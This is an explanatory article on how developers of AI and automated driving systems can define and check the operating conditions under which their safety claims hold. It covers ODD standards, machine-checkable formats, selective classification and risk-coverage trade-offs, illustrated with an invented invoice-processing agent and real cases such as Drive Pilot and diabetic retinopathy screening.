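# Letting AI developers define the domain in which their safety claims hold

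## What a safety claim limited to stated conditions says

A safety claim is a statement that a system's rate or risk of a named harm stays below a stated level under stated conditions. A company that runs driverless shuttles may have good evidence that they rarely hit anyone on a closed campus at 15 mph, but none about motorways in snow, so it will claim safety only on the campus. The operating envelope, or envelope for short, is the full set of conditions under which the developer says its claim holds.

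Engineers have long limited their safety claims to stated conditions. Their main tool for this is the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, quotes a definition that requires the argument to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

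Work on AI has adopted the practice of limiting safety claims to stated conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most often consist of conditional claims supported by empirical evidence. But many "no worse than" claims had no numerical threshold, and at most a tenth of the studies linked the claim to monitoring after release.

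### The parts of a complete claim

Written out in full, a limited claim has this form:

> For system version V, under conditions E, harm H occurs at most at rate r, with confidence c.

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent (a program that uses a language model and software tools to carry out tasks) to process 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent makes errors on 1% of the 7,000 routine invoices and 11% of the 3,000 unusual ones. Its developer claims a 1% error rate "on routine invoices".

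That claim is true. It is also incomplete, and the damage differs with the part that is missing.

Without V, the claim is tied only to a product name, and developers can end up using tests of one model to support promises about its successor. This happens easily with AI because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update outside the application owner's control. They add that prompts, document retrieval and connected tools strongly shape a model's behaviour. The invoice agent's version number therefore has to cover those as well as the model.

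Without E, the developer's claim becomes "the agent errs on 1% of invoices", which is false, since the figure for all 10,000 is 4%.

If a claim doesn't define H, nobody knows what to count. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) uses the safety engineering definition of a hazard as a condition that can result in harm, with a risk that depends on both its probability and its severity. The rate r covers only probability, so the description of H has to cover severity. Unless the developer separates them, a misspelt street name and a €50,000 payment to a stranger each count as one error, so serious harms usually need a separate claim.

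Without the rate r, the claim is reduced to a phrase such as "acceptably safe". Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments", and treat it as a placeholder for more specific claims. A rate also needs a unit, such as invoices or money. One per cent of routine invoices is 70 a month, but those 70 could account for far more or far less than 1% of the money.

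If a claim leaves out c, readers can't tell how much testing supports the number. Suppose a tester draws 100 routine invoices at random and finds one error. The observed rate is 1%, but at 95% confidence the result only rules out true rates above about 4.7%. Confidence of 95% means that if the tester repeated the test many times, the calculated limit would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. With ten errors in 1,000 invoices, the observed rate is still 1%, but the upper limit falls to about 1.7%. A developer with that result therefore cannot claim "at most 1%" with 95% confidence, even though it measured a rate of 1%.

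The complete claim might then read: for the March release, on invoices that meet the attached definition of "routine", the agent records or pays an invoice wrongly in at most 1.7% of cases, with 95% confidence. This is less useful for advertising than the original claim, but an assessor can check every part of it. An assessor here is a regulator, auditor, customer or outside evaluator who judges the developer's claim.

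### What an envelope is, and what it is not

The best-known kind of envelope comes from automated driving. The standard J3016, published by the engineering association SAE International (2021), defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle that operates only within a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. All the conditions must hold at once, so the same vehicle driving at 10 mph on the base after dark is outside its ODD. The international standards body ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving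 automation systems*.

An ODD supplies only E. "Designed to function" describes intent, without specifying a harm, rate or level of confidence. A manufacturer that has published an ODD has said where its vehicle is meant to drive, but still has to show how safely it drives there.

Readers can mistake several other things that developers publish for an envelope, including lists of capabilities. J3016 grades driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much of the driving they do, and SAE International treats this level as separate from the ODD. Level 4, at which the system needs no human to take over, includes both airport shuttles on enclosed tracks and cars on city streets, so an accurate description of a Level 4 system must also give its ODD.

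Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. "System X processes text only" describes a limit on what the system can do. A claim that the system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources describes the conditions for safety. The first claim needs evidence from inspection of the mechanism or adversarial testing, while the second needs proof that the boundary is enforced. Khlaaf uses a lane change to separate system requirements from safety requirements. The system requirement is that the car shall take the correct lane for its turn. The safety requirement is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake or swerve sharply. A car could meet the system requirement on every trip and still fail the safety requirement.

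A disclaimer such as "The agent can make mistakes, so check its output" is also not an envelope, because it applies equally to all 10,000 invoices. The customer can't use it to tell the 1% group from the 11% group, and it doesn't commit the developer to anything.

Terms of use are closer to an envelope because they may contain the same words ("for routine invoices only"), but they bind the customer. If a clerk breaches the terms by giving the agent an unusual invoice, the contract may determine who pays for the resulting error, but it does not prevent it.

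The lack of a defined envelope for deployment matters most for general-purpose AI models. Khlaaf argues that without one, evaluating their risk is intractable because they have so many possible applications. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This is demanding for a developer whose customers invent new uses every week, but an assessor needs a defined population of cases to sample from in order to estimate a rate of harm, and "anything a user might ask" does not define one.

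### Why the developer writes the conditions

The developer usually knows best where its system fails. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, gives two examples from cars. Cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at an oblique angle, and water or ice on the road changes the stopping distance. An outsider would think of the ice, but the effect of the sun's angle is the sort of thing the people who chose the camera know. Hawkins warns that if developers leave an important condition out of the ODD, the safety work may never address it.

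Standards and regulations accept that manufacturers define the operational design domain (ODD). Under J3016, the manufacturer determines the ODD, the level of automation and the proper use of the feature. A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The law firm Sidley notes that the draft global rules require manufacturers to describe the ODD themselves, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. The United Nations (2026) gave countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals six months from 30 July to object to a companion regulation, and that period was still open in early December.

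The arrangement gives developers a conflict of interest, because a narrower E makes the claim easier to support but the product harder to sell. The industry openly acknowledges that the choice is not based only on engineering. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) describes the ODD as defined by the manufacturer "based on numerous factors", including the business model. A footnote in J3016 adds that the choice may reflect "revenue potential and risk management strategies".

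These two pressures do not cancel out, because a developer can state a narrow set of conditions in its safety file and promise a wider one in its sales brochure.

Narrowing the conditions under pressure is also hard to tell apart from good practice. Hawkins advises that a developer may need to restrict the defined conditions further if it cannot demonstrate enough safety within them. This is sound advice, since a shuttle that brakes badly on wet roads should stay in the depot when it rains. But it also lets a developer look at its failures first and then set the conditions to exclude them. The developer of the invoice agent could have defined "routine" before testing, or it could have measured 4% on all invoices and then kept the kinds that went well. It would publish the same sentence either way, so an assessor who sees only that sentence cannot know which happened.

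### Three ways an envelope fails

An envelope can be too narrow to be useful. Coverage is the share of cases in real use that fall inside the envelope, or that the system accepts. The invoice agent's coverage is 70%. Its 1% error rate is a selective risk, which counts errors only over the cases the system accepts and means little without the coverage. If the developer restricted its claim to repeat invoices from one large supplier, the error rate might fall close to zero, but the customer would gain almost nothing.

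Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a real example of an honestly limited safety claim. It was a Level 3 system, so the driver could look away from the road but had to take over on request. In the United States it worked only up to 40 mph and only within California and Nevada, WardsAuto reported. Mercedes paused it in January 2026, according to Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. S&P Global (2026) reported that in Germany, limited utility and regular deactivation disappointed customers who faced a price of €6,000 to €7,000, and that BMW was dropping its own Level 3 system too. Narrow conditions were only part of the cause. Mercedes also pointed to state-by-state certification in the United States, and BMW said that demand was too low for a profit. Mercedes turned to a Level 2 system for launch across the whole United States. Buyers can use it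 on many more roads, but the safety claim is much weaker because the driver must supervise throughout.

An envelope can also be too vague to check. Even J3016, in its examples of ODDs, uses the phrase "fair weather conditions", which leaves open whether drizzle counts, whereas a limit of 25 mph is clear. "Routine invoice" is vague in the same way as "fair weather". Two clerks could disagree about whether an invoice is routine, and after any costly error the developer could reply that the invoice was not routine, so no evidence could count against the claim.

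The remaining fault is an envelope that the developer declares and does not enforce. Enforcement takes several pieces:

- a boundary detector, which is whatever decides during use whether the present case lies inside the envelope;
- abstention, which means declining a case or handing it to someone else instead of acting on it;
- a fallback, which is what the system does once it finds itself outside, such as stopping or handing over control.

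Together these can produce an enforced limit, which the system's design prevents it from crossing, rather than one stated only in a manual or terms of use. Under J3016, manufacturers design Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their own ODD limits and prevent operation outside them. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the feature on, which is central to the long dispute over Tesla's Autopilot.

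Hawkins therefore asks the developer to show that the vehicle operates safely inside the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Lee and colleagues include the same requirements in what they call an envelope-constrained claim, under which the system halts, degrades or hands over to a human once it leaves its validated limits.

The developer of the invoice agent has promised none of this. If the agent cannot recognise unusual invoices, it will process all 10,000 invoices. The claim about routine invoices will still be true, but the customer will receive 330 errors a month that the claim does not cover.

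## Writing the conditions so that someone else can check them

Engineers in automated driving have done the most to replace vague phrases such as "fair weather" with conditions that someone else can check. They start from a shared list of attributes and give each one a limit, preferably with a unit.

### The attribute lists

The main international list is ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) published for describing the ODDs of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. It draws on an earlier British specification called PAS 1883, set out by Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. Both documents sort conditions into three groups:

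- scenery, which covers things that stay in place, such as road types, lane widths, surfaces, junctions, tunnels and roadworks;
- environmental conditions, which include wind, rain, snow, fog, light and the radio or satellite connections that the vehicle needs;
- dynamic elements, meaning other traffic (including parked cars, pedestrians and animals) and the speed of the vehicle itself.

The British standards body has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025).

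A shared list reminds developers of conditions they might forget and gives broad words a fixed meaning. Under PAS 1883, a developer who names a general attribute must comply with everything listed beneath it, so a vehicle whose ODD includes "roundabouts" must handle mini, double and large ones, with or without traffic lights.

The specification requires developers to give rainfall in millimetres per hour and to state the period and area over which they measured it. This matters because a weather radar may show a modest average over several kilometres while a much heavier burst falls on the vehicle.

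Limits still get lost in practice, even in the specification's own worked example from the Capri Project, an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The example presents the same ODD as a table and as text. The table allows the vehicle to drive over snow and standing water in "small depths only", without a figure in millimetres, while the text allows both with no depth limit. The limits on wind (up to 15 metres per second) and rain (up to 10 mm/h) are much more precise, although the rain limit lacks the period and area that the specification requires.

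Another weakness of tables, Khastgir points out, is that they make it hard to show how one condition depends on another. For example, a vehicle might be allowed 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. A table with one row for speed and another for rain would have no obvious place for that rule.

### A format that a computer can check

ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, developed OpenODD, a format for writing such rules so that software can process them. It released the first full version in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Developers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, as structured text or in a language that also describes test scenarios.

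The concept paper that preceded it set two requirements that developers could use for any envelope. ASAM wanted every situation to fall either inside or outside the ODD, with no "probably" in between. It also wanted the developer to choose whether conditions that the description does not mention are included by default (a permissive description) or excluded (a restrictive one).

The restrictive default is better for a safety claim. A developer that writes a permissive description promises safety in conditions it never considered and so cannot have evidence about. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, a 2025 proposal for another checkable format, leaves permissive descriptions aside for now.

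A shared format also lets a customer compare what it needs with what a product can do. In one of ASAM's examples, a city expects dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle's ODD includes none of these, so the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself there.

Software can also search the description for mistakes. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates an ODD into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all the formulas at once. If the solver finds no values that satisfy the ODD's formulas, the conditions contradict one another and no situation can fall inside the ODD. If the user adds a description of the present situation, the solver checks whether that situation is inside. In tests of up to 5,000 situations against an ODD with 1,000 variables, the time needed grew roughly in line with the number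 of situations.

Their example is a parking assistant whose ODD includes curved parking spaces longer than 12 metres, except those that have a puddle or snow *and* lie on the road's shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The solver correctly rejects a snow-covered 13-metre space on the shoulder, but the ODD as written allows the same space if it is off the shoulder and outside the lane. The manufacturer may have intended this, or somebody may have typed "and" instead of "or". The solver cannot detect such a mistake because both versions are consistent, so a person still has to check that the rule is the intended one.

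### Designed for, tested in, and driving in now

A well-written ODD still describes only the conditions that the developer designed for. An assessor needs to distinguish these from the conditions in which the developer tested the system and from the conditions it is operating in at a given moment, which ISO calls the current operational domain.

Suppose a developer designs a campus shuttle for rain of up to 10 mm/h but has tested it only up to 4 mm/h. If the rain reaches 7 mm/h, the shuttle is still inside its ODD, but nobody has evidence about how it behaves in rain that heavy.

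ISO therefore requires a comparison between the test scenarios and the ODD. It also stresses testing outside the ODD, to make sure that people cannot misuse the system in situations it was not designed for. For each condition, an assessor can ask the developer to list the designed range next to the tested range. If the tested range is narrower, the developer should run more tests or narrow the claim.

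ISO 34503 covers neither test procedures for the attributes nor requirements for monitoring them. The developer has to work out separately how the shuttle will detect that it is raining at 7 mm/h.

### Three questions to ask of each condition

Each condition should be measurable at the time of use. "No more than 10 mm/h of rain over the past minute, measured by the vehicle's own rain gauge" meets this test. "No more than 20 mm of rain that day" does not, because nobody knows the total until midnight. "The invoice is not fraudulent" fails for the same reason, since the customer may discover the fraud months after paying.

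*Is the condition independent of the outcome?* *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, by Osborne and Hawkins, collects six definitions of an ODD. One of them is the domain over which an automated vehicle "can operate safely". That describes the purpose of an ODD reasonably well, but it would be useless as a condition because any crash would, by definition, fall outside it. "Invoices that the agent can process reliably" is circular in the same way.

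*Does the condition depend on someone's behaviour?* Developers often assume "an attentive supervisor", which can exclude the hardest part of the safety problem from the claim. In 2018 an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was distracted. That death would not have contradicted a claim that held only "with an attentive supervisor".

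PAS 1883 excludes the human driver from the ODD, although drivers should still take the ODD's limits into account. A developer whose system depends on a supervisor has two honest options. It can replace "attentive" with a condition that equipment can measure, such as the driver having looked at the road within the last two seconds, as confirmed by a camera. Or it can leave attention out of the conditions and measure the rate of harm with ordinary supervisors, including inattentive ones.

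### More combinations than anyone can test

Even if every condition passes these tests, there can be too many combinations of conditions to test. *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (Shakeri, 2024) gives a small example in which three types of road and two times of day produce six combinations, and the vehicle is always in exactly one of them. Ten attributes with four values each produce 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A developer running one test a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to try each combination once. An eleventh attribute with four values would extend that to nearly eight years.

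Tests can therefore only sample the envelope, and the choice of sample affects the result. A common method uses a small set of tests in which every pair of values from different attributes appears at least once. For ten attributes with four values each, a few dozen tests are enough. This finds faults efficiently, but it cannot give a rate of harm, because it gives rare pairs of conditions the same weight as common ones.

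Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much the mix of test cases can change measured accuracy, using a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and gets 86%. Both have tested the same system in the same domain and calculated correctly. In Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, the true figure is 90.7%.

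Wiesbrock's remedy is to add probabilities to the ODD. The developer states how often each condition occurs and how some conditions depend on others, such as temperature on the season. Algorithms then complete the probability model, and testers draw their cases from it. This is demanding, because the developer may not know how often its customers will meet each condition. But any rate in a safety claim already depends on some mix of cases, and writing the mix down lets customers check whether theirs differs.

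Another response is to divide the envelope into parts, which researchers call micro-ODDs, that are small enough to examine thoroughly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a 2019 paper on proving vehicle safety, proposed setting a car's following distance separately for each part, based on the worst case within it. The car then does not have to keep the distance needed on icy roads when it is driving in July.

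Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, applied the idea to a simulated shunting locomotive near Munich. They limited the task to one movement from one track to another, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and split the route into four sections. They placed plain cubes, with edges of up to three metres, on or beside the track instead of listing possible obstacles such as people or animals. They did 56 test runs, covering eight arrangements with seven sizes each, including no cube at all.

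The small domain made the faults easy to find. On curves, the software stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track because its map was too coarse. When there was no obstacle, the locomotive ran past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there. The software detected small cubes but missed those larger than about two metres.

These results apply only to that movement in that weather. To claim safety at night, in rain or on the rest of the yard, a developer would need many more micro-ODDs, and the number of combinations would start to grow again. The approach suits a developer willing to begin with a very narrow claim and extend it one part at a time.

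It is also hard to know when the description is finished. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, a 2025 framework for farm machinery, treats an ODD as verified once no one can identify another scenario that would change it, so verification depends on which scenarios people can think of.

### Differences that matter to the model but not to people

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that an ODD is limited by what its writers can imagine. People write it in their own categories, such as rain, fog and cyclists, and then use it to decide what data to collect and what to test. A machine-learning model receives only arrays of numbers, so it may be sensitive to variations that people have no category for and unaffected by some that people find difficult. Tests based on the ODD can therefore miss dangerous variations and create false confidence.

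Their position paper supports this with two examples rather than measurements. In one, an image-recognition model labelled a photograph of street art on a building as a bus. In the other, the Tempe crash, the system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian with the bicycle and lost track of where she was heading.

The locomotive gives some further support. Most people would expect a three-metre box to be easier to notice than a half-metre one, and would test mostly small objects. The locomotive's software found obstacles with a conventional method of grouping laser measurements, and the researchers blamed its default settings, so the mismatch is not limited to machine learning.

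Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model to find the domain in which it performs well, then correcting the human description to match. They say they are unsure how feasible this is. The corrected description could also go out of date each time the developer retrains the model.

People who write ODDs reasonably reply that the first description can be revised. Osborne and Hawkins recommend starting with a coarse description and adding detail only where safety analysis shows that it matters. In their example, moisture may be dangerous as water on the floor or as drops on the camera lens. Until the designers have chosen the tyres and the camera, nobody knows whether "rainfall" is the right thing to specify. Hawkins adds that operating experience can show where a description needs more detail.

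The description can also have more than one version. In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives each layer of a design its own ODD, including the machine-learning parts. A regulator could then read about fog while the camera engineers work with contrast and brightness. PAS 1883 already gives one reason for doing this, which is that "visibility" relates to human sight and so applies directly only to sensors that use the same wavelengths.

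This reply deals only with sensitivities that somebody has discovered. The best protection against undiscovered ones is to test on a random sample of real cases from inside the envelope. Such a sample includes unnamed variations in roughly the proportions in which they occur, so the measured rate can be sound even if the categories are poor. But the sample may contain few or none of the rare variations, and the rate may stop holding if an unnamed variation becomes more common.

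### "Routine invoices", rewritten

The developer of the invoice agent can now replace its vague word. An invoice is routine if, when it arrives, all of the following are true:

1. The supplier sent it as an electronic invoice with separate data fields, in euros and with no more than 40 lines.
2. The supplier is on the customer's approved list, and the customer has paid at least three of its invoices in the past 12 months.
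3. The bank account matches the one in the supplier's record.
4. The invoice quotes an open purchase order, and its total is within 2% of the amount outstanding on that order.
5. The total is at most €5,000, or at most €1,000 if anyone has changed the supplier's bank details in the past 90 days.
6. The customer's ledger contains no other invoice from that supplier with the same number.

Under the restrictive default, any invoice that fails a condition, or that the software cannot check, is not routine. The fifth condition is linked, like the lower speed limit in rain. An agent that could also email suppliers or edit their records would need further conditions covering those powers.

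The other conditions depend on the first. If the agent had to read the total from a scanned page, it could misread €48,000 as €4,800 and treat the invoice as under the limit, even though the limit is meant to contain such errors. With separate data fields, an ordinary program can do the checking. The drawback is that suppliers who send scans fall outside the envelope.

The conditions leave out "the invoice is genuine" because nobody can establish that when the invoice arrives. They also leave out "a clerk has checked the amount" because that depends on how careful the clerk was, whereas an open purchase order is a record that either exists or does not. Unlike the other conditions, the 40-line limit rules out invoices that no clerk would think unusual. The developer might add it after finding in tests that the agent makes more mistakes on long invoices.

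The developer cannot reuse its old figures with this definition. The 7,000 invoices a month and the 1% error rate were for what its staff had previously meant by "routine", and the six conditions will cover a different set of invoices. The developer has to settle the conditions first, then count how many invoices meet them and measure the error rate on a fresh sample.

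## Measuring what is gained and lost by excluding hard cases

The developer gets coverage by counting the invoices that meet its conditions, and selective risk by testing the agent on them. Both measures come from selective classification, the study of systems that may decline a case. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, compares such a system to a family doctor with a puzzling patient. The doctor can risk a wrong diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes more time and money.

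### Coverage, selective risk and total errors

A selective classifier consists of a predictor f, which gives an answer for any case X, and an acceptance rule g, which equals 1 if the system acts on the case and 0 if it abstains. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the standard definitions. E means the average over all cases, and in the simplest version the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

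> Coverage = E[g(X)]
>
> Selective risk = E[loss · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Under the developer's original definition of "routine", the agent made 70 errors on 7,000 routine invoices and 330 on 3,000 unusual ones. If g accepts only routine invoices, coverage is 7,000 out of 10,000, or 70%. Errors on accepted invoices make up 0.7% of all invoices (70 out of 10,000), and dividing that by the coverage gives a selective risk of 1%.

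In this example g is a written rule. Most research instead uses a confidence score from the model and accepts every case that scores above some threshold. The formulas are the same either way.

Neither figure tells the customer what happens to the other 3,000 invoices:

| Who handles the unusual invoices | Agent's errors | People's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, under a claim about all invoices | 400 | 0 | 400 (4%) |
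| People with a 3% error rate | 70 | 90 | 160 (1.6%) |
| The agent, because nothing enforces the limit | 400 | 0 | 400 (4%) |

The developer can advertise "1% errors at 70% coverage" whether or not the envelope is enforced. Without enforcement, the agent accepts every invoice, and 70% is only the share that falls inside the envelope. The developer can then call 330 of the 400 errors "out of scope".

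Even an enforced limit helps only if the people who take over do better than the agent. If they also erred on 11% of the unusual invoices, the total would still be 400 errors. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers often have no good grounds for assuming that unaided people do better on the uncertain cases. In one of their examples, a model abstains from predicting whether a borrower will default, and the loan officer has no better access to the future than the model had. The developer should therefore measure people's error rate specifically on the excluded cases, since clerks who err on 3% of all invoices may do worse on the unusual ones.

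### The risk-coverage curve

A developer can usually move the boundary. Suppose the unusual invoices come in three kinds, with 1,000 of each. The agent errs on 4% of those with a small price difference, 9% of those in a foreign currency and 20% of those without a purchase order. If the developer admits one kind at a time and clerks with a 3% error rate handle the rest, the results are:

| Coverage | Agent's errors | Selective risk | Total errors, including clerks' |
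|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 1.0% | 160 |
| 80% | 110 | 1.4% | 170 |
| 90% | 200 | 2.2% | 230 |
| 100% | 400 | 4.0% | 400 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A tester can draw it by sorting the test cases from highest to lowest confidence score and calculating the selective risk after adding each one.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this trade-off with a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It misclassified about 6.5% of all the pictures. The error rate fell to 2.6% when it accepted 90% of them, and to 0.9% when it accepted 79%. These figures imply that the network would have correctly classified roughly three-quarters of the 21% it rejected in the last case, so most of those abstentions were unnecessary.

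In theory a system could do much better. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves with the curve from a perfect ranking, which puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. With a perfect ranking, the invoice agent, which is 96% accurate, could accept 96% of its invoices, or 9,600 a month, without making a mistake.

Real systems fall short partly because some cases are ambiguous and partly because models are confident about some of their mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot found that the usual ways of recalibrating confidence scores barely help. If recalibration lowers one score from 99% to 90% and another from 95% to 80%, the order stays the same, so at any given coverage the system accepts the same cases.

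A developer cannot rely on choosing the best-known method. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no clear winner. An assessor should ask for the curve of error rate against the share of cases answered, measured on the developer's own task.

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If a model makes one error in ten test cases, and that error has the highest confidence, the average is 0.29. Moving the error to second place lowers the average by 0.10, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only about 0.01.

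Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of cases, including rejected ones, which gives 0.7% for the routine invoices. Each move by one place then changes the area by the same amount. Using this measure changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

Any area, however, averages over levels of coverage that the customer will never use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests abstention in scientific reasoning, also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which is more useful for judging a limited claim. A selective risk is hard to interpret without its coverage, because a developer can lower the risk by having the system decline more cases. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods for estimating uncertainty, warns that a model allowed to decline almost everything can easily reach the best possible score while giving most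 people no useful answer.

### Choosing a point on the curve

A developer can cap the selective risk and accept as many cases as possible. A cap of 2% would limit the invoice agent to 80% coverage. Alternatively, the developer can set a minimum coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible. A minimum of 90% would give a selective risk of 2.2%.

The older approach assigns a penalty to abstaining. Chow described the best rule for this in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose an error has a penalty of 1, an abstention has a penalty of c, and the system's answer is right with probability p. Acting has an average penalty of 1 − p, so abstaining is better when 1 − p is greater than c, that is, when p is below 1 − c.

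Suppose an invoice error costs the customer €100. A clerk's time costs €3 per invoice, and the clerk's 3% error rate adds €3 on average. Handing an invoice to a clerk therefore costs €6, so c is 0.06 and the agent should act only when its confidence is at least 94%. Routine invoices and those with a small price difference meet that threshold on average, which gives a coverage of 80%. Errors and clerks' time then cost €23,000 a month, compared with €25,000 at 70% coverage, €26,000 at 90% and €40,000 at 100%.

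The cheapest choice produces ten more errors than the narrowest one. If each error cost €1,000 instead, c would fall to 0.033, and the agent should take only the routine invoices.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the cap, the minimum coverage and Chow's price all lead to the same kind of strategy. The system accepts the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to some threshold, and the three approaches differ only in how they set that threshold. An assessor can therefore work out the price that any cap implies. A developer that stops at 80% coverage is treating a handover as 4% to 9% as bad as an error, and the customer may disagree with that weighting.

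Many developers prefer to cap the error rate on the cases a system accepts, because the harm from declining a case is hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an automated car that hands control back to its driver, where it is hard to say how bad the handover is compared with a crash. Developers can also use statistical methods to choose the threshold for declining cases so that the cap holds with a stated confidence.

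Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. An agent that reports 97% confidence on foreign-currency invoices but gets only 91% of them right will process invoices that it should hand over. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Tests of language models can apply the same idea by penalising a wrong answer more than a refusal.

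### Weighting coverage by real use and severity

Coverage on a test set may be very different from coverage in use. Google developed a system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, and MIT Technology Review covered the results in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The system was more than 90% accurate, but it rejected photographs below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

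After those abstentions, clinics told the patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses believed some of these patients were healthy, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing the photographs.

Published accuracy figures often leave out patients whose images are unreadable. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of eye screening, cites a count of about 31 studies that excluded unreadable images from their results. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, closely parallels the case of the unenforced invoice limit. The software normally prompts the user to retake a low-quality photograph, but the study did not use this function, and the system graded every image whatever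 its quality. The researchers then removed patients from the analysis if a human grader could not read either eye. The published accuracy therefore applies to patients whom a person had screened for readable images.

The excluded patients are also unlikely to be typical. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, people with unreadable images had an average age of 72 and were older than the rest. At their next screening, 10% had retinopathy and another 28% still had unreadable images.

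High coverage can also result from failing to detect cases that should be excluded. In an Indian field study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, the software accepted 99.5% of images, while human graders considered 7.3% of the eyes unreadable. Many of those eyes had cataracts. The software's quality check missed most of the images that people could not read.

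A better way to report results is to count an unreadable image as a referral to a specialist. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues, 2023) lists several studies that did so. Every patient then stays in the results, and referring a healthy person counts against the system.

For the invoice agent, the developer should measure coverage on each customer's own invoices. A customer whose invoices are half routine and half unusual will get 50% coverage, whatever the test set contained. The developer should also weight cases by what is at stake, using the formula E[w(X) · g(X)] / E[w(X)], where w is the weight of each case. If routine invoices average €500 and unusual ones €5,000, the agent handles 70% of the invoices but only 19% of the money. Money is only a rough measure of severity, since a late payment of €500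 may hurt a small supplier more than a late payment of €5,000 hurts a large one.

### Unequal effects on different groups

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets where models tend to rely on misleading clues. One contains chest X-rays of patients who may have fluid around a lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the people most likely to need a diagnosis.

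Average accuracy rose on all five datasets when models abstained more often. On a dataset of sentence pairs, answering only half the examples instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the models abstained more.

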